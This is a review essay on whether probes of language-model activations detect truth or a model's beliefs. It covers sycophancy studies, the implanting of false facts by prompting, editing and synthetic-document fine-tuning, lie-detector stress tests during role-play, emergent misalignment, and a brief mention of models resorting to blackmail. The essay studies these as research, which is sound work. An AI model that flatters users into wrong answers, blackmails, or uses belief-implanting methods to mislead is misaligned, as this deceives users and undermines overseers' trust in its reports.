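Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a much simpler reason for a false output. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" all 1,200 times it was asked whether a proposed conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, so the model was right exactly half of the time. The invalid conclusions differed from valid ones by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". A linear probe, always tested on a logical structure left out of its training, was right 89.8 percent of the time.

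Villuri and colleagues then checked the model's output probabilities. The model scored "yes" above "no" every time, so it always answered "yes", but the margin tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. The margin distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe, so most of the information the probe found was also in the output probabilities. When the researchers required a larger margin for "yes", using a single threshold fitted on other logical structures, the model's accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

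The model answered "yes" for all 1,200 conclusions, and it also answered "yes" nearly every time when the researchers negated the question. It is unlikely to have believed both that a conclusion followed and that it didn't, so the "yes" was probably a habit of answering, and the margin is better evidence of what the model believed. If the output probabilities were its credences, it would have believed that all 1,200 conclusions followed and only been more confident about the valid ones.

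Some of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. A probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, even though nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows without them. But for conclusions that used the same words and reversed who did what, the score was 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them. So the model did represent something about whether the conclusion followed.

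The probe also recovered little when the model had little information about the right answer. The second task was to judge whether a stated final position was right after a series of moves on a grid. The small model again always output "yes". The probe scored 0.704 on paths of two or three moves, but only 0.581 on paths of four to six.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. This may well explain part of the large gap that Liu and colleagues found on CREAK, but it applies less easily to the other studies. Burns and colleagues had already adjusted the threshold so that each model gave both answers equally often, and UnifiedQA still fell to 70.9 percent. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, a misplaced threshold cannot lower K, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the order unchanged.

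### Agreeing with a user's mistake

The model that agreed with its user about Sydney may have kept the right answer and hidden it, or the user's remark may have changed what it believed. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that much of this behavior, usually called sycophancy, is a change of belief on too little evidence. They took questions that four leading models answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models changed their answers in response to claims from users, but did so much more often when the same claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers usually chose the source's.

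Shapira and colleagues also told the models who would see the answer. If a model agreed only to please the user, it should have gone back to the right answer when told that only a private grader would see its reply. It gave way about as often in both cases. This is fairly good evidence against deliberate flattery, though they note that they cannot directly establish what a model thinks beyond what it says. If they are right, a model that gives way no longer has the right answer in the sense that matters here, even if it would give that answer in a fresh conversation.

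*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) assumes that a model keeps its belief after a user proposes a different answer, which Shapira and colleagues dispute. It records the model's initial reply to a question, such as the integral of x², as the model's "true belief". If the user then proposes a different answer and the model agrees, the example counts as the model contradicting its own belief. An advantage of this design over the others is that it takes the belief from the model's own answer, so the belief could be false.

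### What the answer key leaves out

Most of these researchers had the correct answers and counted a model's answer as knowledge only if it matched. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) gives a sensible reason for this in its work on sycophancy. A model that agrees with a falsehood might not know it is false, so the paper keeps only facts that the model judges correctly. But as with the simple facts in the previous section, the results then cannot show whether a probe follows the truth or the model's belief.

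In Gekhman and colleagues' study, the probe's top choice was correct on only 32 percent of questions on average, even with the right answer on the list. Some of the wrong choices on the other 68 percent may be errors by the probe, and others may be answers that the model believed. The definition of K relies on an answer key and treats both as missing knowledge.

Suppose the possible capitals of Australia are Canberra, Sydney and Perth, and a probe perfectly reads the model that believes the capital is Sydney. The probe ranks Sydney first, Canberra second and Perth third. K is 0.5, because Canberra ranks above only one of the two wrong answers. A model with no idea what the capital is, and so with random scores, would also get 0.5 on average. On the factive reading this is acceptable, because neither model knows the capital. But a researcher who wants to know what the models believe can't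 use K to distinguish a firm mistake from no opinion.

The same problem arises in Villuri and colleagues' results for a larger model, Qwen3-4B, which answered 82 of the 1,200 questions wrongly. The probe gave the right verdict on 52 of these (63.4 percent). On the other 30, the probe and the output agreed on the wrong answer, and the model may simply have been mistaken.

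## When the model itself is mistaken

When a probe and an output agree on a wrong answer, as they did on those last 30 questions, the model may believe the answer, but the agreement does not prove it. As in the example with 1,000 statements, researchers can tell whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's beliefs only by using statements the model is wrong about. To get such statements, some researchers give a model a false belief. Others collect wrong answers that models produce on their own, or have a model speak as a person who held false beliefs.

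Suppose a truth probe classifies "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. The model may believe the statement, and the probe may have detected that belief. But the probe may instead measure plausibility. Sydney is large and famous, so the statement resembles true ones, and such a probe could classify it as true even if the model has stored Canberra as the capital. The probe may also have failed to transfer, because a pattern that correlates with truth in the text researchers fitted it to may correlate with something else in the text they apply it to.

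A researcher who uses "latent knowledge" in the non-factive sense has to find out which explanation is right, because the phrase applies only if the model believes the statement.

### Three ways to implant a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and examined how deeply the model came to believe them. They sorted the facts by how hard they should be for a model to accept. "Egregious" facts contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. "Subtle" ones are technical falsehoods that sound reasonable, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest are false reports of recent events, some from before the end of the model's training data and others from after it, when the model had learned nothing that contradicted them.

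For each fact, the researchers started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. They then tried to implant it by three methods:

- **Prompting** leaves the model's weights as they are. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) to make the false fact as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective one.
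- **Mechanistic editing** changes the weights directly, so that the model links a subject to a new object. For example, the best temperature for baking a cake becomes 450°F instead of 350°F. The method handles one sentence at a time, so the researchers broke each description into single claims.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning** continues the model's training on 40,000 invented documents that support the false fact, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents, because otherwise the model brought up the fact in unrelated conversations.

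They trained standard truth probes on 200 statements about unrelated matters, such as whether a certain airline is a company. To apply the probes to an implanted fact, they took multiple-choice questions about it and turned each into a pair of statements, one with the true answer and one with the false answer. Their "implanted belief rate" counts how often the probe gets both statements the wrong way round:

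$$\text{implanted belief rate} = \frac{\text{pairs with the false answer classified as true and the true answer as false}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A probe that classified everything as true would score 0, and one that classified each statement as true or false with equal probability would score 25 percent on average. A high rate therefore cannot come from a general tendency to classify statements as true.

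The rate was high for most facts after prompting and after document training, but not for the most egregious ones. Editing did poorly throughout the study, often changing one consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief.

On this measure, prompting and document training look much alike, but the models behaved very differently. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. Models trained on documents mostly kept to the implanted fact, while prompted models often dropped it. Prompted models also backed down more often when debating another model. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted models did not really believe what they said.

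The standard probe therefore classified as true many claims that the model did not hold firmly. The multiple-choice format may partly explain this. The two statements in a pair differ only in their final letter, "A" or "B", and the probe uses the activations at that letter. If a prompt firmly states that the inverse cube law holds, the model will predict the letter for that answer, whether or not it represents the law as true. A probe that detected only the predicted answer would therefore classify many such claims as true.

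When the researchers used full sentences instead of letters, the rates were more moderate. But the probe then often favored the false statements in the original model too, which suggests that it transferred poorly to that format. They found better evidence for belief when they applied the standard probe while telling the model to examine its beliefs. The rate fell more for prompted models than for those trained on documents, in line with their behavior.

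### Probes trained to catch the implanted facts

A standard probe measures activations along a single direction. An implanted falsehood could look like a truth along that direction and still differ from truths in some other way. To check, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 topics they had left alone. They trained what they call adversarial probes to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, and tested each probe on the remaining one.

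These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. The ones they missed all came from document training, namely all the false facts about events after the end of the model's training data and three of the five about earlier events. The model represented those falsehoods in the same way as truths along any direction that these probes could find.

A model may believe a falsehood even if an adversarial probe catches it, since the truth labels came from the researchers. They found that one such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or unsurprising. The invented documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have been detecting this difference. Similarly, someone who could trace a person's beliefs to their sources might identify the false ones by noticing which came from tabloids, even though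 the person believes them all.

The 20 true facts partly address this problem. They also came from invented documents, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting that origin. When the researchers left the true facts out of the training, the probes detected more of the falsehoods about events before the model's training cutoff.

The adversarial test is therefore more informative when it fails to detect a falsehood. For the egregious facts, which it did detect, there is also behavioral evidence. The model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated it. Whether this is a weak belief or no belief depends on what a belief requires, which the next section discusses.

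### Words for "false" in the activations

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" showed up in a model's middle layer while it produced an answer. They expected to find some sign of doubt when a model repeats something it takes to be false. To translate the layer's activations into words, they used a Jacobian lens, which relies on a linear map that approximates how the layer affects the final layer, where the model chooses its next token. This method needs no truth labels.

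In the original model, Qwen3-8B, these words were much more prominent when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. The researchers then used documents to train 25 versions of the model, each on its own false fact. In these versions, the words were no more prominent for the false fact the model had learned than for true facts, but they were still prominent for other false facts.

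This comparison counts against one form of the plausibility explanation. The wording of a false fact is equally plausible whichever model processes it, yet the result depended on what the model had learned. However, training on thousands of documents that support a statement also makes the model assign a much higher probability to its text, so the experiment does not separate the model's belief in a fact from the probability it assigns to the text stating it.

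It also casts some doubt on the standard probe's result for prompting. The original Qwen model registered a false fact in its prompt as false, while Slocum and colleagues' probe classified most prompted falsehoods as true. Slocum and colleagues used a larger model and more persuasive prompts, so both results could be right. But their probe may have responded to the expected answer.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained a single model to accept any fact that appears inside a special tag in its prompt. They used about 10,000 false facts for training and tested the model on new ones. Words for "false" almost disappeared for these facts too. But when a user pushed back, the model gave up the facts more readily than the versions trained on a single fact did. So a model can stop registering a claim as false without holding to it firmly.

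### Wrong answers that models give on their own

An implanted belief might differ from an ordinary mistake. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied errors that three small models made without any tampering. They asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." A model might answer "Hillary Clinton", who was born in Chicago. In a separate conversation, they asked the model where Clinton was born, and they kept the wrong answer for their test only if the reply conflicted with it. Each model therefore had the information to correct every wrong answer it was tested on.

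Yang and Jia then let the model continue writing after its answer to see whether it would retract it. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest retraction rate in the study, retracting 26 percent of its wrong answers to questions like the one about politicians. The lowest rate, 1.5 percent, came from Olmo2-7B on questions that asked for the child of a named parent. When the models didn't retract a wrong answer, they might have registered the error without mentioning it, or they might have taken the answer to be right at that moment.

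To test whether models register their own errors, Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 answers to questions from three public datasets. Half of the answers were correct, and GPT-4-turbo had written the wrong ones. Yang and Jia then applied the probes to the models' own answers. The probes should have separated right answers from wrong ones if the models had registered their errors, but they did so poorly. They were much better at predicting whether a model would take its answer back, and models tended to take back answers that the probes had scored low. Yang and Jia conclude that the probes detect a momentary belief, which can conflict with what the model has stored.

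If this view is right, a model can know something in the factive sense and still be mistaken about it. It knows that Clinton was born in Chicago, because it says so in a separate conversation, but when it names her as a politician from New York, it takes that answer to be correct. People make similar mistakes, as when someone who knows that a friend is vegetarian orders chicken for both of them.

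A further experiment tests whether this state influences what the model does next. For each layer, the researchers subtracted the average activations for wrong answers in the public datasets from the average for correct ones. They then added or subtracted the resulting list of numbers, v, at the last token of a new answer:

$$h' = h \pm \alpha v,$$

where h is the list of activations and α sets the strength of the change. When they subtracted v, the models took back more than 70 percent of all their answers. When they added it, the models took back almost none.

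The subtraction did not make the models better at finding their errors. One version added the word "is" after each answer so that the model could not simply stop. Llama 3.1 8B then took back 97 percent of its wrong answers on the questions about politicians and similar people, but it rejected correct answers just as readily, and only half of the answers it took back were wrong. We would expect this if the direction represents whether the model accepts an answer rather than whether the answer is true.

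Marks and Tegmark's results showed that influence on behavior does not prove belief. But Yang and Jia also tested the model's uncertainty, and it was a much weaker predictor of retraction. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to state whether each of its answers was correct. The fine-tuned model identified 85 percent of its wrong answers to the questions about politicians and similar people, and the original probes matched the facts more closely than before. Since the probes were not retrained, the improvement must have come from the model's activations.

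The match with the facts may also have been weak because Yang and Jia's probes learned from errors that GPT-4-turbo wrote, which may differ from the errors a model makes itself. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training probes on the models' own right and wrong answers.

They separated two kinds of error. A model asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may answer "Chicago", because the name and the city often appear together. For an obscure person such as Brenda Johnston, it has nothing to draw on and may guess "Portland". To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A large change meant that the wrong answer depended on something the model associated with the name. For Llama-3-8B,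 the AUROC for telling correct answers from each kind of error was as follows:

| Signal | Errors from a strong association | Errors without one |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer, with no probe | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The probes for the middle column were trained on 1,000 errors of this kind and 1,000 correct answers. They still did only moderately better than guessing, so unsuitable training data cannot be the main problem. The model's activations when it recalls a strong false association are much like those when it recalls a fact. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something, true or false.

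This fits the view that probes detect belief but does not establish it. A model may link Obama to Chicago strongly enough to complete the sentence that way and still answer "Honolulu" to a direct question. The probe at the last token also reached 0.69, above the chance level of 0.5, so the activations contained some information that distinguished these errors from correct answers.

Such errors are more common on familiar subjects. They made up 14 percent of Llama's answers about people and things whose Wikipedia pages get the most visits, but 1 percent of its answers about those whose pages get the fewest. A user who trusts a model more on famous people will encounter more of the errors that a probe is likely to miss.

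### Speaking as someone from another era

Many people in Darwin's time believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses such outdated beliefs to test whether a model that speaks as a historical figure also adopts that person's worldview. It covers ten historical figures and five general types of person from past eras. For each, it compares 120 falsehoods that the person would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Both groups are false, so a probe that tracked only truth should not favor either.

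The researchers made the model adopt each character by describing the character in a system prompt, supplying biographical questions and answers, or fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character. They also used a longer procedure called Open Character Training, which starts with a written account of the character's voice and worldview and trains the model on descriptions of itself as that character.

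To compare scores across models, they placed them on a common scale:

$$\text{calibrated score} = \frac{s - F}{T - F},$$

where s is the probe's score for a statement, F is its average score for false statements and T its average for true ones. A typical falsehood therefore scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1.

In Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning on answers in character raised the score of the era's false beliefs by only 0.05. Prompting and biographical facts also changed the model's output but had little effect on what the model represented as true. Most of this role-play therefore belongs with the cases in the previous section, where the output is false but the model has the right answer. Open Character Training raised the score somewhat more, by 0.12.

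The researchers had each model assert one of the era's false beliefs and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model fine-tuned on in-character answers stood by its claim 14 percent of the time, and the model trained with Open Character Training did so 62 percent of the time.

The largest change came from training on bad medical advice, which had nothing to do with historical characters. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many other areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. After this training, the probe's score for falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56 percent of the time. If the probe is right, the model became mistaken about history in addition to saying worse things.

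The paper warns that its probes may track coherence or likelihood, because they learned from straightforward factual statements, while the era's false beliefs sound plausible. Its results support this warning. After the model was fine-tuned on answers in character, the era's false beliefs scored 0.43 on average. Fine-tuning had added only 0.05, so the average was about 0.38 before it. A modern model presumably rejects the aether and most of the other claims, so if the probe measured only belief, they should have scored close to 0 before fine-tuning.

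In one of the paper's checks, the researchers trained another probe to separate claims that a character would endorse from those it would reject. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the truth probe does not simply track what the character would say, but it could still respond to plausibility rather than truth.

The model defended about 7 percent of the statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27 percent of those one standard deviation above. The link remained when the researchers used the change in a statement's score during training instead of the score itself, which would cancel out any plausibility the statement had from the start. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, so the score is only slightly useful for predicting whether the model will defend a particular claim.

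### Common misconceptions and conspiracy theories

It can be hard to tell whether a model believes a misconception that is still common. *HalluLens* (2025) describes TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions mostly about such misconceptions. Models may learn to repeat these claims because they appear often in training text, and in the original tests larger models tended to be less truthful. But that text also contains corrections, so a current model may have learned that a claim is both popular and false. If a probe classified one of these misconceptions as true, a researcher would first have to check whether the model accepted it.

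Some evidence suggests that models represent popularity and truth differently. Slocum and colleagues found that their adversarial probe counted one feature against a statement's truth, and that this feature became active on conspiracy theories, such as the claim that nuclear bombs do not exist. The feature counted against these claims even though they are widely discussed.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by having three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, an astrologer and a conspiracy theorist. In its usual role as a helpful assistant, a model says that the 1969 Moon landing was real, but as the conspiracy theorist it says that the government filmed the landing on a Hollywood set. The researchers placed both answers after the same instruction to be a conspiracy theorist, so that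 a probe could not tell them apart by their prompts.

They also built tests in which the correct answer has some other property that could mislead a probe. In one, a scoring rule rewards false answers and the examples follow it, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one. In another, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The model's answer is either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. For Llama 3.3 70B, three related probes had these AUROC scores for ranking the correct answer higher:

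| What the researchers fitted the probe to | Both answers after the character's prompt | False answer more probable | False answer follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Chat format, with forced wrong answers added | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the researchers presented the same training statements in chat format and read the activations at the end of the reply, the score rose to 0.885. The model had not changed, so its apparent shift toward the conspiracy theorist's beliefs was largely due to the plain probe failing to transfer. Someone using only that probe might conclude that the model had largely adopted those beliefs.

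The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training data also included questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, which taught the probe to ignore whether an answer obeys the prompt. It scored 0.976, so the model still represented its usual answer while playing the character. In the implanting experiments, by contrast, the internal state changed along with the output.

In the probability test, probes fitted to simple facts scored the correct answer higher even when the wrong one was more probable, so they were not just measuring how plausible an answer was to the model. But they did very badly when the wrong answer followed an instruction. A similar weakness might explain why Slocum and colleagues' probes classified falsehoods from a system prompt as true, though von Klinski and colleagues did not test those probes.

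Von Klinski and colleagues call the model's usual answer its "default belief", which need not be true. But they discarded every question the assistant answered wrongly, so their best probe's score of 0.976 cannot show whether the probe follows the default belief or the truth.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) got a different result with long conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, they also trained their probes on examples in which the model had to give the opposite of the right answer. They then replayed a conversation in which a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe favored the correct answers to questions about chakras before the conversation and the wrong ones afterward. Its scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, so the probe had not stopped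 working.

Lampinen and colleagues still doubt that the model changed its beliefs, and think its representations adapt to the role it is playing. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the probe's result switched back and forth as the tested model took each side. A science-fiction story in the conversation had a much weaker effect. Von Klinski and colleagues used a short character description and a single question, so their probe might also fail over a conversation this long.

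### Which experiment separates which explanation

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) reports that, across 16 models, common probing methods did not give a reliable direction for truth that carried over to new settings. The models also had a signal for statements that were neither true nor false, separate from their signals for true and false statements. A probe with only two possible results has to classify such statements as true or false, so when it classifies a falsehood as true, the model may have no view about it.

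The other experiments each rule out less than it may seem, because they vary different things:

| Result | What it counts against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact stops registering as false only in the model trained on it (Sutradhar and Roger) | Plausible wording as the cause | Belief, or greater familiarity with the text |
| Probes trained on a model's own associated errors still confuse them with correct answers (Cheang and colleagues) | Failed transfer | Belief, or a strong association without belief |
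| A probe's direction predicts and changes retraction (Yang and Jia) | Failed transfer, if that means the probe's scores are noise | Belief, or another state that leads to retraction |
| Outdated beliefs score about 0.38 before any role-play (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*) | Belief as the only thing measured | Plausibility or failed transfer |
| Changing the format of a probe's training data restores the model's usual answers (von Klinski and colleagues) | A real change of belief during role-play | Failed transfer of the original probe |

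The evidence that probes can track a model's mistaken beliefs is strongest for falsehoods the model learned from many documents and for answers it is about to stand by. The evidence is weakest for falsehoods that appear only in a prompt, because a model may go along with these for reasons that have little to do with what it believes, and the standard probes distinguish poorly between the two.

Belief and familiarity are the hardest to separate, because training a model on a falsehood increases both. The probability test could help if researchers applied it to a model with an implanted belief. Suppose that a model has learned from documents that cakes bake at 450°F, and that a scoring rule now rewards false answers. If the model believes what it learned, it will treat 350°F as a false answer and expect to give it. The possible probes would then behave differently:

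| What the probe tracks | Favored temperature normally | Favored temperature when false answers earn points |
|---|---|---|
| The model's belief | 450°F | 450°F |
| The answer the model expects | 450°F | 350°F |
| The truth | 350°F | 350°F |

A probe that failed to transfer would not show any of these patterns consistently across many implanted facts. The test would also need implanted facts that the model maintains when challenged, because a model that never accepted 450°F would have no mistaken belief for the probe to find.

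## What makes an internal state a belief

A model that represents a falsehood as true does not necessarily have a false belief. A fuel gauge can read "full" when the tank is empty, but nobody thinks it believes the tank is full. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument that Sydney is the capital of Australia also represents a falsehood without believing it. A researcher who attributes "latent beliefs" to a model therefore needs a way to tell beliefs from other internal states.

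Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look for a mechanism by which a model marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses those marks to generate text. A state can meet each requirement to a degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. They leave open whether any language model has a state that meets the requirements well enough.

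### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Accuracy requires that the state be right fairly often on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Suppose a model has an internal state that tracks what is true in a fantasy novel set on a flat Earth. This state could guide the model whenever it continues the story, but it would fail the accuracy requirement because it is wrong about the shape of the Earth and much else.

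Coherence requires the state to mark logically related sentences consistently. If it marks a sentence as true, it should mark the negation as false, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". This consistency should extend to combinations, such as two statements joined by "and". A state that registers only whether "Canberra" and "capital" occur together would fail, because it would respond identically to "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital".

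Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure how far a set of credences q is from the nearest coherent set p. With squared distance, one of several options they consider, the measure is

$$L^*(q) = \min_{p \text{ coherent}} \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2.$$

Suppose that a model has a credence of 0.7 that Sydney is the capital and 0.5 that it is not. These should add up to 1. The nearest pair that does is 0.6 and 0.4, so the incoherence is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The coherent pair is also closer to the truth, whatever the truth is. If we penalize each credence by its squared distance from 1 for a true statement and from 0 for a false one, the totals are:

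| Credences | Penalty if Sydney is the capital | Penalty if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Hess and Levine present a theorem showing that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate. Coherence therefore brings a small gain in accuracy, but it does not reveal facts such as which city is a country's capital. They suggest we might say a model "has beliefs" about some claims if probes on different layers, applied to different wordings, nearly agree on one set of probabilities. If the probes conflict, either the model has no beliefs about those claims or the probes have failed to detect them.

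Uniformity requires that the same representation, decoded in the same way, work across subjects. A state that marked truth for comparisons of numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, because it lets researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects that lack labels for training a probe. They accept that a model could track the truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense. Uniformity therefore has more to do with whether people can find a belief than with what makes a state a belief.

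To meet the requirement of use, a state must be one the model relies on to produce its output, in the way one relies on a belief. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and recommends the umbrella. If researchers shift that representation toward "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, they have evidence that the model used it. The pattern that linked Canberra to text about parliaments would not meet this requirement, because the Sydney model never used it.

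Marks and Tegmark's results showed that influence on behavior does not prove belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four standards to representations of emotion inside models. Intervening on these representations changes how often models resort to blackmail or agree with users' mistakes, which is strong evidence that they meet the standard of use. But the standard of accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotions, because an emotion is neither true nor false.

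### Why beliefs must be mostly true

Requiring accuracy seems to remove the main advantage of the word "belief". The non-factive reading was supposed to allow a model's internal state to be false, but under this requirement the state must be mostly right to count as a belief.

An accuracy requirement is compatible with false beliefs because it applies to the whole state, not to each belief. Suppose a state classifies 950 of 1,000 simple statements correctly, but classifies "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. The state passes the accuracy test, so all 1,000 classifications can count as beliefs, including the one about Sydney. The factive reading excludes the 50 errors from latent knowledge, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

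Herrmann and Levinstein want the state to be mostly right because beliefs should help explain why a model succeeds. If a state distinguishes truths from falsehoods poorly, and its errors make no difference to the model's performance, we gain nothing by calling it a belief. They compare this to Donald Davidson's account of interpreting a stranger whose language we don't speak. We could never work out what the stranger's words mean without assuming they are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, though we need not assume this about less obvious subjects, such as monetary policy.

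A model whose developers filled its training data with falsehoods is a harder case. It might have a coherent, uniform internal state that it always uses and that is wrong about almost everything. Most people would say the developers had deceived the model, which implies that it has false beliefs. But under the accuracy standard, it has hardly any beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable given its evidence, rather than accurate. They call this position tenable but less useful, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the high-quality internet. In a footnote, they concede that reasonableness might suit models trained on specially curated or synthetic text. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on invented documents are a mild version of this case. Each had learned only one false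 fact, so its internal state could still meet the accuracy requirement.

The case of the deceived model suggests that accuracy is better used to find beliefs than to define them. Herrmann and Levinstein come close to this view when they call true beliefs a "pragmatic starting point" and hope to extend the method to systematic errors later. A researcher could locate a state using questions the model gets right, then read the same state on questions it may get wrong. This works only if the other standards rule out states that merely agree with the model's beliefs on easy questions.

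### Probes on negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested coherence in a simple way. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30B, a model with 60 layers, and then added negations, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The probes had these accuracies on scientific facts:

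| Layer | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

For the last column, the researchers trained new probes on data that also included the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies. These probes still did only slightly better than guessing.

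A probe that always ignored "not" would label each negated statement the same as the original. It would be wrong wherever it had been right, so an accuracy of 82 percent would fall to about 18 percent. The actual accuracies are between 18 and 50 percent, as they would be if the probes responded to negation only some of the time. What these probes read was therefore too incoherent to be a belief.

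Contrast-consistent search can find probes that are coherent, in the narrow sense that the method rewards, but not accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to pairs made of a statement and its negation, and it found probes whose outputs were almost perfectly consistent within each pair but whose accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. On two of the three layers tested, the nonlinear probes had learned to separate sentences that contained a negation from those that did not.

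Neither result shows that LLaMA had no beliefs, because a probe can miss a belief that exists. Levinstein and Herrmann expected more negations in the training data to produce better probes, and Marks and Tegmark's probes, trained on statements about cities and their negations, did work on other subjects. But a probe's success on negated sentences rules out only one alternative to belief. A probe that tracks whether most people believe a sentence would also reverse its output under negation for uncontroversial facts.

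### Relevant and irrelevant context

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) examines how preceding sentences affect a probe's classification of a sentence as true or false. The paper has appeared with two subtitles, one about "belief directions" and the other about "truth directions".

One example is the question of whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt may first state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. A belief should respond to such premises, so a change in the probe's score is not a fault in itself. With Llama2-7b, a probe trained on questions without premises gave an average probability of 0.78 to answers that the premises supported and 0.24 to answers that they contradicted. Without premises, the average was 0.50.

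When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters, the probe's scores moved 1.04 times as much as they did with the real premises. With unrelated statements, they moved 0.90 times as much. For a probe trained with premises present, these figures fell to 0.52 and 0.58. A person whose opinion about daylight in New York shifted after reading gibberish would hardly have a settled belief about it. The model may likewise have had no settled belief, or the probe may have mixed the model's belief with some other response to the text.

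The same study found some evidence that Llama2-13b uses the probe's direction in its inferences, even though irrelevant text also affects it. Moving the representation of a premise toward "false" along this direction made answers that the premise supported less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and answers that it contradicted more probable.

These models are old, but probes still transfer unreliably. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe can be nearly perfect on the kind of data it was trained on and worse than chance elsewhere. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports an exception, in which moving from plain text to chat format shifted its probe's scores up or down but did not change the direction that separates true from false.

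### Statements on which a model has no view

A linear probe for truth calculates one number from a model's activations on a statement, and a cutoff determines whether the statement is labeled "true" or "false". The probe can calculate this number from any activations, so it labels every statement, even one about which the model has no belief.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this with statements about places that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They generated the names from letter patterns in real ones, then searched a geographical database and Google to remove any that matched a real place. A model cannot have learned where Staakess is, so they labeled these statements "neither".

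An obvious remedy is to let the probe abstain when a score falls between "true" and "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a separate set of true and false statements to find which scores were typical of each, and had the probe abstain when a score was typical of neither or both. But for Llama-3-8B, the probe still labelled most statements about invented cities as true or false. It also gave confident labels to words such as "city" and "of", before the sentence had claimed anything. A state labelled "true" at that point cannot be a belief in what the sentence says.

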